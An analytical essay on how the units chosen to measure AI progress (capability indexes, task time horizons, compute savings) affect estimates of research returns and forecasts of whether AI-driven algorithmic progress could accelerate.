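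Raw accuracy may work just as well as capability scores in the middle of the range. Ho and colleagues also tried a model in which accuracy rises linearly with capability between 0 and 100 percent, and it fitted the data as well as the S-shaped curve did. We therefore can't tell from their data whether going from 80 to 90 percent takes twice as large a gain in capability as going from 50 to 60.

Measured progress also depends on the choice of benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Going from 20 to 80 percent accuracy takes a gain of about 35 points on Epoch AI's capability index for WeirdML and about 13 for ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of the best models, that is roughly two and a half years of progress for WeirdML and less than a year for ARC-AGI. An economist who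 counted ideas by accuracy would find AI research more than twice as productive on ARC-AGI, although the models and researchers were the same.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

This comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a continuously updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model scores higher if it does better on harder tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

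These two numbers are arbitrary, so only differences in points can measure ideas, as with Elo ratings. Between the two models, the score rises by 15 percent on the index but by more than a third on the original scale. Matching the two scales at these models suggests that a doubling of effective compute corresponds to about three index points. The conversion is rough because the two versions use different statistical methods.

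The index uses no information about compute or release dates, so a straight line between capability and the logarithm of compute would be a finding, not something built into the scale. However, the size of a point on the index depends on the curve assumed to relate capability to accuracy. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale and compress another, bending the line.

Equal steps on the scale also do not match people's sense of progress. When Ho and colleagues extended their data to earlier years, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1 unit, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later gain less noticeable, and warn that the scores of the oldest models are unreliable.

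### Task time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed a measure in a more familiar unit, time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

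According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Going from one hour to two therefore counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from eight hours to sixteen.

We can find the compute saving behind such a step by combining two equations from Ho and colleagues. They found that capability predicts the logarithm of the horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), with

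horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · capability − 4.58)

Capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of log effective compute, and 3.69 × 0.168 is 0.62, so the horizon is proportional to

(A · F)^0.62

Each doubling of the horizon then takes about a threefold rise in effective compute, whatever the starting point. Across the range of estimates of k, the required rise is between 2.6-fold and 4.8-fold. Equal percentage increases in the horizon, unlike equal increases in hours, therefore correspond to equal proportional compute savings. Measuring output by the horizon instead of by compute savings multiplies r by 0.62.

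The proportional unit also makes it easier to compare kinds of work. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. If that gap were constant, the horizons would differ in hours but double at the same rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends across the domains it covers.

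For some work, however, the horizon may not exist, because no particular length marks the limit of what a model can do if its success rate doesn't fall as tasks get longer. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. METR thinks price should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer would need, and has no explanation for the result.

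### What recent trends imply

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best index score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, and a September 2026 update by Epoch AI estimates 14. Estimates of growth in the time horizon vary more. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. That estimate predates a correction that lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that METR's 80 percent horizon doubled every 4.2 months.

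Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year, the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, and research effort doubles from the first year to the second.

| Unit of output | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 15 | 15 | halves |
| Doublings of the horizon | 3 | 3 | halves |
| Hours of horizon | 7 | 56 | rises fourfold |

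Each researcher contributes half as much as before if output is measured in index points or doublings of the horizon. If it is measured in hours, output grows explosively and each researcher contributes four times as much. The same discrepancy arose with transistor counts.

Output has been constant in index points only in recent years. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. When they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38 percent of the time on average. Growth in the horizon also seemed to speed up at about the same time, which makes a false alarm less likely, though both measures rely on tests of similar skills.

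The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, a notice it added in May 2026 along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a human eight hours or more, so the suite has few tasks that can show where the strongest models begin to fail.

METR's estimates of how long people take also contain errors. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30 percent, but could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent. A 30 percent error is about half a doubling, or two months of progress at the recent pace. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, the same error is nearly five hours, which is more than o3's horizon. Counting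 ideas in hours therefore gives the most weight to the longest horizons, which are the least reliably measured.

### Separating research from compute

All these trends include the effect of larger training runs. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year. They attribute about 0.3 units of that to algorithmic improvements, including better data. Crediting researchers with the whole rise would nearly double their measured output.

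A gain of 0.3 units a year is equivalent to about a sixfold saving in compute, but the estimates ranged from no saving to 50-fold. Algorithms and training compute have improved together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. If the share due to compute stayed constant, the trend in research productivity would be the same whether or not compute's contribution was included. If that share grew, research would be adding less each year even while scores rose steadily.

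### Besiroglu's estimate from benchmark scores

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, applied Bloom and colleagues' question to AI. According to Clancy, Besiroglu measured research effort by the number of different authors publishing on a topic, and output by progress on standard benchmarks, including 56 measures for computer vision. The number of vision researchers rose about tenfold, but progress did not speed up, so improvement per researcher fell. Besiroglu found the same pattern in language processing and in machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items.

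The size of such a fall depends on the score. Suppose accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent in one period and from 80 to 90 percent in a later one, while research effort grows tenfold. Research productivity falls tenfold when measured by raw accuracy, about fivefold by log-odds, and about fourfold by the logarithm of the error rate. All three show a decline because the later gain is much less than ten times the earlier one on each measure.

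Vision models improved partly because developers trained them with more compute, which is a harder problem for the thesis. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that compute explains 71 percent of the variation in performance on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. In their 2022 paper, which covers 151 vision models, they therefore treated compute and researchers' skills as separate inputs to research.

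*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) also includes computing resources and labour, but one of its output measures is an index of the best results across many benchmarks. This index rises when models improve and also when researchers create new benchmarks. A new benchmark may well be a useful idea, but it doesn't improve what models can do or save any compute.

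## Which unit a calculation of AI research feedback needs

When AI systems do AI research, a better algorithm increases research effort because the same hardware can do more research, and this may bring the next improvement sooner. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the returns to research, and on the conversion exponent, m, the number of doublings of effective research effort that come with each doubling of A. Both numbers change with the output measure, so a forecaster has to use the same measure for both.

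### When progress accelerates

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Research effort, S, is then proportional to A^m, and the idea production function becomes

(growth rate of A) = constant · A^(−β) · A^(mλ) = constant · A^(mλ − β)

The growth rate rises with A if mλ is larger than β. As long as β is above zero, we can divide both by it to get

m · r > 1

If the product is exactly one, A grows at a constant percentage rate. If the product is below one, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth slows.

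If r = 0.8 and m = 1.5, each doubling of A brings 1.5 doublings of research effort, and each of those eventually brings 0.8 doublings of A, so one doubling of A leads to 1.2 more. With λ = 1, β is 1.25 and the growth rate of A is proportional to A to the power of one quarter. If the first doubling of A takes a year, the second takes about ten months and the tenth about two and a half. In the equation, A reaches infinity after a little over six years, though real algorithms would run into some limit first. If m is 1 instead, one doubling of A leads to only 0.8 more, and each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before.

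### Why the unit cancels

Measuring progress by A^k instead of A multiplies r by k, as with transistors and feature widths, and divides m by k. If research effort is proportional to A^1.5, it is proportional to (A²)^0.75, because doubling A² takes only half a doubling of A. In units of A², r is 1.6 and m is 0.75, so their product is still 1.2.

The table does the same for two capability measures, using the exponents derived from the fits by Ho and colleagues and by Gundlach and colleagues.

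| Output measure | Power of the compute saving | r | m | m · r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute saving | 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Compute saving, squared | 2 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Task time horizon | 0.62 | 0.50 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Inverse of the remaining loss | 0.093 | 0.074 | 16 | 1.2 |

It is a mistake to take r from one row and m from another. With r from the squared measure and m from the plain one, their product is 2.4, which forecasts a sharp acceleration. The reverse gives 0.6 and a slowdown. The mistake is easy to make because r usually comes from a historical series, while m comes from reasoning about how many AI researchers a computer can run. Someone who estimated r from time horizons and then assumed m = 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies that can run, would be mixing units without noticing.

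This also means that an r above one has no special meaning until we know m. In the table, r ranges from 0.07 to 1.6 even though every row describes the same accelerating technology.

### Harder to find, yet faster

When λ and m are both one, the condition for acceleration is that β is below one, which is also the condition for ideas to get easier to find in the level unit. The two conditions match because, with m at one, the number of AI researchers that the hardware can run is proportional to A, so an absolute gain in A adds a proportional number of researchers. Research productivity in the level unit is then the number of new researchers that each existing one adds per year, like a birth rate.

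Suppose the hardware runs 1,000 AI researchers, and in a year they raise efficiency by 10 percent. The hardware can now run 1,100, so each researcher has added a tenth of a researcher. If β is one half, then by the time there are 4,000 researchers, each adds a fifth of a researcher per year, and efficiency grows by 20 percent a year. Percentage growth per researcher has halved, so ideas have been getting harder to find in the proportional unit even though progress has sped up.

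A decline in research productivity like the one Bloom and colleagues measured therefore doesn't rule out acceleration, since such a decline requires only that β be above zero. Their estimates for computer chips show an 18-fold decline and an r of about 5. For the American economy, by contrast, β is above 3, and a feedback loop with the economy's parameters would need an m of more than 3 to accelerate.

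Forecasters on both sides generally accept that β is above zero for AI software too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Erdil and colleagues and a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the conclusion that past discoveries don't by themselves make algorithmic progress accelerate. The forecasters disagree about what happens once better algorithms also provide AI researchers.

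If λ is below one, the condition is stricter, as Stockfish shows. Its β is 0.48, so a given number of tests produces growing absolute gains in efficiency. But λ is only 0.39, and with m at one the product is about 0.8. A Stockfish that did its own research on fixed hardware would therefore improve more and more slowly, even though ideas measured in the level unit get easier to find for a given amount of effort.

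### How a better algorithm becomes research effort

The value of m is easiest to work out when a new method reduces the computation needed to run a model. If the method halves the computation per task, the same hardware can run twice as many copies, so m is one.

The developer could instead run the same number of copies twice as fast, which is worth more than doubling the number of copies if λ is below one. If λ is one half, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace of progress, but the same researchers working twice as fast also double it, provided their experiments can keep up. One doubling of speed then has the same effect as two doublings of headcount, so m is 2. An analyst could account for this advantage by raising λ and leaving m at one, but raising both would count it twice.

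Most estimates of r for AI measure savings in training compute, though, and a model that takes less compute to train doesn't necessarily take less to run. Among the image classifiers that Hernandez and Brown compared, a 44-fold saving in training compute came with only a twofold saving in the compute needed to classify each image. If these savings had been used only to run more copies, m would have been about 0.18. For GoogLeNet, which needed more operations per image than AlexNet, m would have been negative. In the NanoGPT speedrun, too, training on fewer tokens did not reduce the compute needed to run the finished model.

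A training saving contributes more if the developer spends the same amount of computation as before and gets a more able model. To convert ability into research effort, we need to know how many copies of the old model the new one is worth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models effective AI labour as

K · C^γ

where K is the computation used to run AI researchers and C is their capability. From a 2023 study of how developers can trade computation in training against computation in use, it derives a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, with C defined as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that definition, C rises with training compute to the power of 6.5. Multiplying the exponents gives an m of about 1 to 2, so a doubling of training efficiency would be worth between one and two doublings of the number of copies.

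The next table applies these values to the median r for computer vision, 1.4, which refers to training efficiency.

| Use of the training saving | m | m · r |
|---|---|---|
| More copies of an equally able model, at the classifiers' ratio | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| A more able model, lower estimate | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| A more able model, higher estimate | 1.95 | 2.7 |

The same r falls far below the threshold in the first row and well above it in the last. Image classifiers don't do research, so the first row only illustrates the size of the adjustment. The other two rows are also weak evidence, because the 2023 study predates today's reasoning models and the estimate of γ combines results from two studies with different tasks and model generations. Still, uncertainty about m is at least as large here as the statistical uncertainty about r.

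Since training and running costs can improve separately, a more careful calculation tracks both. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does so, with training efficiency and inference efficiency (the work a model does per unit of computation when in use) as two output measures, each with its own diminishing returns. If the exponents are constant and every doubling of inference efficiency doubles the number of copies, its condition for acceleration simplifies to

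(r for inference) + q · (r for training) > 1

where q is the number of doublings of copies that a doubling of training efficiency is worth. With both values of r at 0.6 and q at one, the sum is 1.2. Neither kind of progress could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could. An analyst who looked at one series, found r below one and stopped there would miss it.

### How published estimates handle the conversion

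Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which accompanied the survey by Erdil and colleagues, defines efficiency as the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation produces. Research effort then equals efficiency times the stock of hardware, so m is one by definition and r must exceed one to pass the threshold.

But the data don't measure efficiency in research hours. Stockfish is the closest match, because its compute savings apply to running the program. Epoch AI considers the Stockfish r of 0.83 weak evidence against acceleration, but that reading depends on m being one. If m were above about 1.2, the central estimate would exceed the threshold. If r were one standard error higher, m would only need to be above about 1.02. Epoch AI warns that the threshold does not strictly apply to computer vision, where the data measure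 training efficiency, or to reinforcement learning, where they measure sample efficiency. Its medians for those fields are above one, but they can't count as evidence of acceleration until someone converts them to efficiency in research hours.

Other writers put the conversion inside r. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* defines the input as effective labour, meaning AI systems weighted by their capability. Its r is above one if doubling this labour yields enough research to more than double the effective labour of later generations. In that unit m is one, and r equals what m · r would be if output were measured in compute savings. Multiplying this r by the m for compute savings would count the conversion twice. This definition is the most convenient for a forecast, but nobody has a historical series of effective AI labour, so the estimate still has to convert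 some other series.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how earlier forecasts made the conversion through automation. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE divided research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow to go from automating 20 percent of the tasks to automating all of them. With hardware fixed, effective compute doubles whenever A does.

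The AI Futures model separates research taste, roughly the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, from the rate at which experiments get done. In the model, λ is one and m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Better taste can then drive an acceleration by itself if m is greater than β, or equivalently if m · r > 1, where r = 1/β. The units match because the model measures software efficiency and effective compute on the same scale. With the parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, the condition has a 38 percent chance of holding. Many of the simulations that fail it still show fast progress, so the threshold is a poor guide to speed over a few years. In a 2025 sequel to Davidson's study with Eth, Davidson and Thomas Houlden examined how fast and how large an acceleration might be.

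METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a simplified version with the same two weak spots. METR's key uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks, the quantities behind r and m. Of the parameters METR varied, a higher β and slower automation delayed near-complete automation the most. At current rates of growth in compute and algorithms, software efficiency in the model rises between a thousandfold and a hundred-million-fold by 2035, while research output rises only 300- to 3,000-fold.

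### A calibration in index points

The most explicit treatment of units is the calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It splits m into two parts:

m = (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to A)

Each response is an elasticity. According to a footnote, the second elasticity depends on how one scales capability, but the product of the two does not, because stretching the scale raises one elasticity and lowers the other by the same factor. The same cancellation occurred one step earlier in the loop.

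The scale still has to be one on which percentages make sense, so the paper uses the exponential of the index, which makes each extra point the same proportional rise. It estimates the elasticity of capability to A from the relationship between index scores and training compute, which gives 6.5. It calculates r by dividing the logarithm of a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency by the logarithm of a threefold yearly rise in research effort, which gives 1. Acceleration then requires the elasticity of research effort to capability to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each index point would have to raise research productivity by roughly 15 percent.

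To see whether AI meets this condition, the paper compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Engineers at Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which makes m about 0.56 and the product little more than half the threshold. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would give only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

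The estimate of r is very uncertain, so the margin is less secure than it looks. The paper lists several estimates of algorithmic progress besides the one it uses. The table changes only that rate and keeps the paper's other assumptions.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | r | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training, small scale | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training, frontier scale | 0.83 | 0.18 |
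| 3-fold | Pre-training, the paper's choice | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 10-fold | All stages | 2.1 | 0.07 |

With the tenfold rate, the 9 percent estimate would exceed the threshold. The last two rows arguably match index scores better, because those scores reflect every stage of training. The paper instead combines a rate for pre-training with a capability measure for finished models. This is a mild case of mixed units, and it biases the result against acceleration if the later stages have improved faster. However, research effort may have grown more than threefold, which would mean a lower r because the same progress took more effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

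Errors in the slope don't cancel either. An elasticity of 6.5 means that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 index points. The rough match between the index and Ho and colleagues' original scale gave about three points per doubling. That lower slope would raise the needed elasticity to about 0.23, and rescaling the index can't settle which slope is right.

The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise in the elasticity. If the last four points had doubled research productivity, the recent elasticity would be about 0.17, above the paper's threshold, even if the average were low. According to the paper, the elasticity is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The paper's conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable on these figures, but the calculation is too rough to show how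 far off the threshold is.

The response could rise for several reasons, one being that laboratories can spend more on AI researchers. If laboratories divide their budgets efficiently and the response follows the formula for effective AI labour, the response equals γ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems. If γ is 0.3, that share would have to exceed about half for the response to reach 0.15, and if γ is 0.15, even a share of 100 percent would fall just short. The actual share is unknown because laboratories don't publish it.

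### Reasons to expect a smaller product

Scarce computation for experiments is a separate constraint, whichever unit is used. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, account for it by giving experimental compute about two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third. Adding AI labour then has only a third of the effect it had before this adjustment, which lowers the returns from around one to well below one.

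The historical estimates may also credit researchers with gains that came from better hardware. Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers explore more demanding algorithms. If so, an r that compares software gains with the number of researchers is too high for a loop on fixed hardware. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large training runs because they expected larger runs. With hardware fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs. No one has observed frontier research under those conditions, so past data can't show how productive it would be.

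It is also doubtful that m is constant. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. More copies of the robot clear those branches sooner, but once they are bare, further copies add almost nothing until someone builds a taller robot. If AI research works this way, more copies and more able models are not interchangeable in the feedback calculation, and no single exponent describes both.

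METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun gives some support to this picture. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model both put the human cost of each 1 percent speedup at roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. The figure is very uncertain, and most of those hours went into ideas that failed. Six AI models then worked on an already optimised program, with up to $10,000 each for computation. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. METR expressed both costs per percentage improvement, so people and agents can be compared in a single unit. However, the experiment covers one small, heavily optimised program, where easy improvements were already scarce, and it measures the effect of giving agents more computation, not of making them more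 able.

Finally, m should be based on models' ability to improve algorithms, whereas the index covers a wide range of skills. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the two and finds that only the narrower ability enters the condition. If models improve faster at optimising code than at everything else, an m estimated from index points will be too low, and algorithms could accelerate while the economy changes little. But the narrow ability may not extend to the discoveries that let models learn well in unfamiliar settings, and the loop would then speed up only the kind of algorithmic progress that agents are already good at.

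## Limits that break proportional measures

The feedback equation lets A grow forever because it assumes a better algorithm can always cut the remaining computation by some percentage. But real programs need some minimum amount of computation, and most tests have a top score. Close to such a limit, each idea can bring a smaller percentage gain even if researchers find ideas as easily as before. In some comparisons, no percentage gain can be calculated because the older method could never match the newer one.

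### A floor on cost

Suppose that a training run costs 1,000 units of computation and that no algorithm can reach the target score with fewer than 10. A constant number of researchers find one idea a year, and each idea halves the cost above the floor. After n ideas, the run costs

10 + 990/2^n

| Idea | Cost before | Cost after | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 505 | 49.5% |
| 2nd | 505 | 257.5 | 49.0% |
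| 4th | 133.8 | 71.9 | 46.3% |
| 6th | 40.9 | 25.5 | 37.8% |
| 8th | 17.7 | 13.9 | 21.8% |
| 10th | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.1% |

With λ at one, Bloom and colleagues' method gives a β of about 0.05 and an r of about 21 for the first four ideas, 0.6 and 1.7 for the fifth to eighth, and 2.7 and 0.4 for the eighth to tenth. An analyst who ignores the cost floor would conclude that the returns to research had collapsed, even though the researchers halved the removable cost every year.

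Subtracting the floor before calculating percentages fixes this, but only if the analyst knows where the floor is. If the analyst guesses 5 when the floor is 10, the eighth idea seems to cut the removable cost by 30 percent instead of 50. If the guess is 13, the cut seems to be 82 percent. Data on the early ideas do little to locate the floor, because noise would hide the difference between savings of 49.5, 49.0 and 48.1 percent and a steady 49 percent.

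A floor can come from the makeup of a program as well as from a law of nature. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a program whose cost is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI systems can improve. The cost of the other part is then a floor on the total. In the example, the improvable part makes up 99 percent of the cost at the start and 28 percent after eight ideas, so each halving of that part cuts the total by a smaller percentage. Progress comes as a "growth spurt" that stalls unless someone also improves the other part.

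Some components have their own low limits on improvement. If the kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, already run at 50 percent efficiency, better kernels can at most double it.

We can use the NanoGPT speedrun to test whether a floor explains a real slowdown. Between the winter of 2024–2025 and the following year, its rate of percentage improvement fell more than sixfold. The record stood at about 77 seconds in June 2026, so any floor must be lower than that. If we assume a floor of 75 seconds and measure only the time above it, the rate still fell about threefold. A floor could therefore account for part of the slowdown, but contestants also seem to have used up the larger improvements. If a floor is near, the next 1 percent speedup would take more than the 16 hours of work per percent that The Decoder reports.

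### A cap on the score

A test score can stop rising while the technology keeps improving. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 very hard mathematics problems, reached that point in 2026. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the technology outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, or about 42 of the 43. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after the model also solved the last problem no AI had solved.

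A better model can gain at most 2.4 percentage points. Error rates and log-odds avoid this compression, because going from 41 right answers to 42 halves the errors and roughly doubles the odds. But a model that solves all 43 problems has an error rate of zero and infinite odds, so on either logarithmic scale, solving the last problem counts as infinitely many ideas.

Statisticians often keep such numbers finite by adding half a question to the counts of right and wrong answers. Going from 42 to 43 right answers then cuts the error rate by a factor of 3. If they added a tenth of a question instead, the factor would be 11, so the size of the last step depends mostly on the correction.

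A single error is also too few to estimate the error rate reliably. If the 43 problems were a random sample from a large pool, one miss would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from below 0.1 percent to about 12 percent. The only real remedy is a harder or longer test.

When scores are not close to the cap, log-odds are a better fix than the error rate for a test that starts out very hard. If scores rise from 5 to 50 percent and then to 95 percent, the odds rise 19-fold each time. The error rate falls by less than half in the first step and by 90 percent in the second, so measuring by error rate misses most of the early progress.

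Neither repair works properly if the true cap is below 100 percent, as happens when the official answers contain mistakes. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42 percent of its problems. Suppose that 5 percent of a test's answers are wrong, so a perfect model scores 95 percent. A model that halves its real mistakes twice goes from 75 to 85 to 90 percent. Its measured error rate falls by 40 percent and then by 33 percent, and its odds rise 1.9-fold and then 1.6-fold, so both measures show a slowdown even though the model halved its real mistakes each time.

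Prediction loss has a similar limit, an unavoidable part that analysts estimate and subtract. As with the cost floor, an error in the estimate matters more as models get closer to the limit.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same fix to a different capped measure, the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can perform. He tracks the share that only humans can do and assumes it falls by a constant percentage for each 1 percent rise in the level of technology. Moving from 90 to 95 percent automation then counts as much as moving from 95 to 97.5 percent. His measure can improve indefinitely, although research never becomes fully automated.

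### A missing baseline

A compute saving can be measured only if the old method can reach the target score. Suppose an old method's error rate is 10 percent plus 1,000/C percentage points, where C is computation, and a new method's is 5 percent plus the same amount. For a target of 20 percent, the old method needs 100 units and the new method needs 67, so the saving is 1.5-fold. At 11 percent the saving is sixfold, and at 10.1 percent it is 51-fold. The old method can't reach 8 percent with any amount of computation, so the saving there is infinite or, more sensibly, undefined.

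Savings that grow with scale are still finite at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues got finite figures at the frontier because they extrapolated the LSTM's curve, which assumes that a large enough LSTM would match a modern Transformer. If the LSTM stopped improving below that level, no finite saving would describe the improvement beyond the point where it stopped.

The same difficulty arises when researchers ask how much better today's methods are at the frontier. They can fairly easily measure how much less computation an old level of performance now takes, which a commenter on the post *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* called "downwards" progress. To measure progress upwards, Tom Davidson suggested training the best possible model with the computation that GPT-2 used, then asking how much computation the methods of GPT-2's time would have needed to match it.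 Nobody ran those methods at such a scale, so the answer has to be extrapolated, and the extrapolated curve may not reach that performance with any finite amount of computation.

Analysts could instead compare each method with its immediate predecessor at a target both can reach, then multiply the savings. This always gives a finite number, but the result depends on the targets, and the product of separately measured savings need not equal the combined saving.

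A baseline can also be missing for research effort. Standard models count researchers in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Davidson replied to a similar objection by building the comparison in small steps. In his illustration, researchers who are one standard deviation more productive are worth three times as many ordinary ones and speed up progress 1.5-fold. Six such steps raise the pace about 11-fold and correspond to 729 times as many ordinary researchers. Davidson granted that in reality perhaps no number of average people could achieve such a speedup. The conversion works only if each further step in ability helps as much as the first.

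### Physical limits on hardware

Physics sets a fairly clear limit on the energy efficiency of computer chips. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and at room temperature it allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, assumes about ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers, which allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, so their energy efficiency could rise about three million-fold, which is between 21 and 22 doublings.

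Current types of chips will probably reach their limit much sooner, partly because transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that about a 200-fold improvement remains, which is fewer than eight doublings. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

Hardware limits restrict F, the computation that developers can afford, but they don't determine how few operations an algorithm needs. A depends on what developers get from each operation. A critic of Davidson's estimates pointed out that known physical limits barely constrain how efficient learning could become.

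### How much room software has

A fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. This proves that A has a ceiling, but not how high it is. Most estimates of its height start from human learning, the only known example of more efficient learning.

Forethought uses an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. The note assumed that GPT-6, then still in the future, would take 10^29 operations to train. If the operations were equally useful, human learning would be 100,000 times as efficient as GPT-6's training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the same very rough gap for language models.

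The calculation leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn. If part of that process counts as training, the gap is smaller. The gap also depends on how many digital operations are equivalent to a brain's activity, which nobody can measure directly. Even so, the brain is good evidence that far more efficient learning is possible.

Estimates of how far learning efficiency could improve beyond the brain's have much weaker support. Davidson and Thomas Houlden argued in 2025 that the brain gets too little training for its size, and that people spend only a small part of their lives on focused study. Better teaching material, they suggested, might make learning at least 3 times, and perhaps 300 times, as efficient. They also allowed a 3- to 30-fold gain for a fundamentally better learning algorithm, since evolution searches blindly and has to work with living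 tissue.

Multiplying the low guesses gave a 10^4-fold gain over the brain. The high guesses gave 10^12, which was cut to 10^10 because it seemed extreme and some gains might overlap. In the full forecast, software could improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 after AI systems first become able to automate AI research.

| Source | Starting point | Remaining gain in efficiency | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
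| *GATE* | software in 2025 | 10^5 | 17 |
| Forethought | GPT-6, as the note imagined it | 10^9 to 10^15, midpoint 10^12 | 30 to 50, midpoint 40 |
| Davidson and Houlden | first AI able to automate AI research | 10^6 to 10^16 | 20 to 53 |

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the lowest figure and calls it highly speculative. One of its three arguments uses a theorem about how many parameters a network needs to fit its data smoothly. Another uses a comparison between the brain's 10^24 operations and Davidson's earlier estimate that training human-level AI with existing methods would take 10^36. That comparison alone would suggest a 10^12-fold gap. For the third, *GATE* notes that algorithms had already improved about 10^4-fold since 2014 and judges another 10^4-fold improvement more likely than not. This is a reason to expect at least that much progress, so it only weakly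 supports a ceiling.

The unit affects how large the disagreement looks. The ceiling of 10^12 is ten million times higher than the ceiling of 10^5, but only about 2.4 times as far away in doublings. If each doubling takes a similar time, the distance in doublings matters more for forecasting dates.

### Objections to the estimates

A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's post asked why better data might improve learning 300-fold rather than 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold. The commenter found no argument in the paper that ruled out the larger numbers, and worried that a formal simulation would make guesses look like evidence. Davidson conceded that the estimate for a better learning algorithm was "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people with relevant expertise, asked them to guess the gains, and had others review the results.

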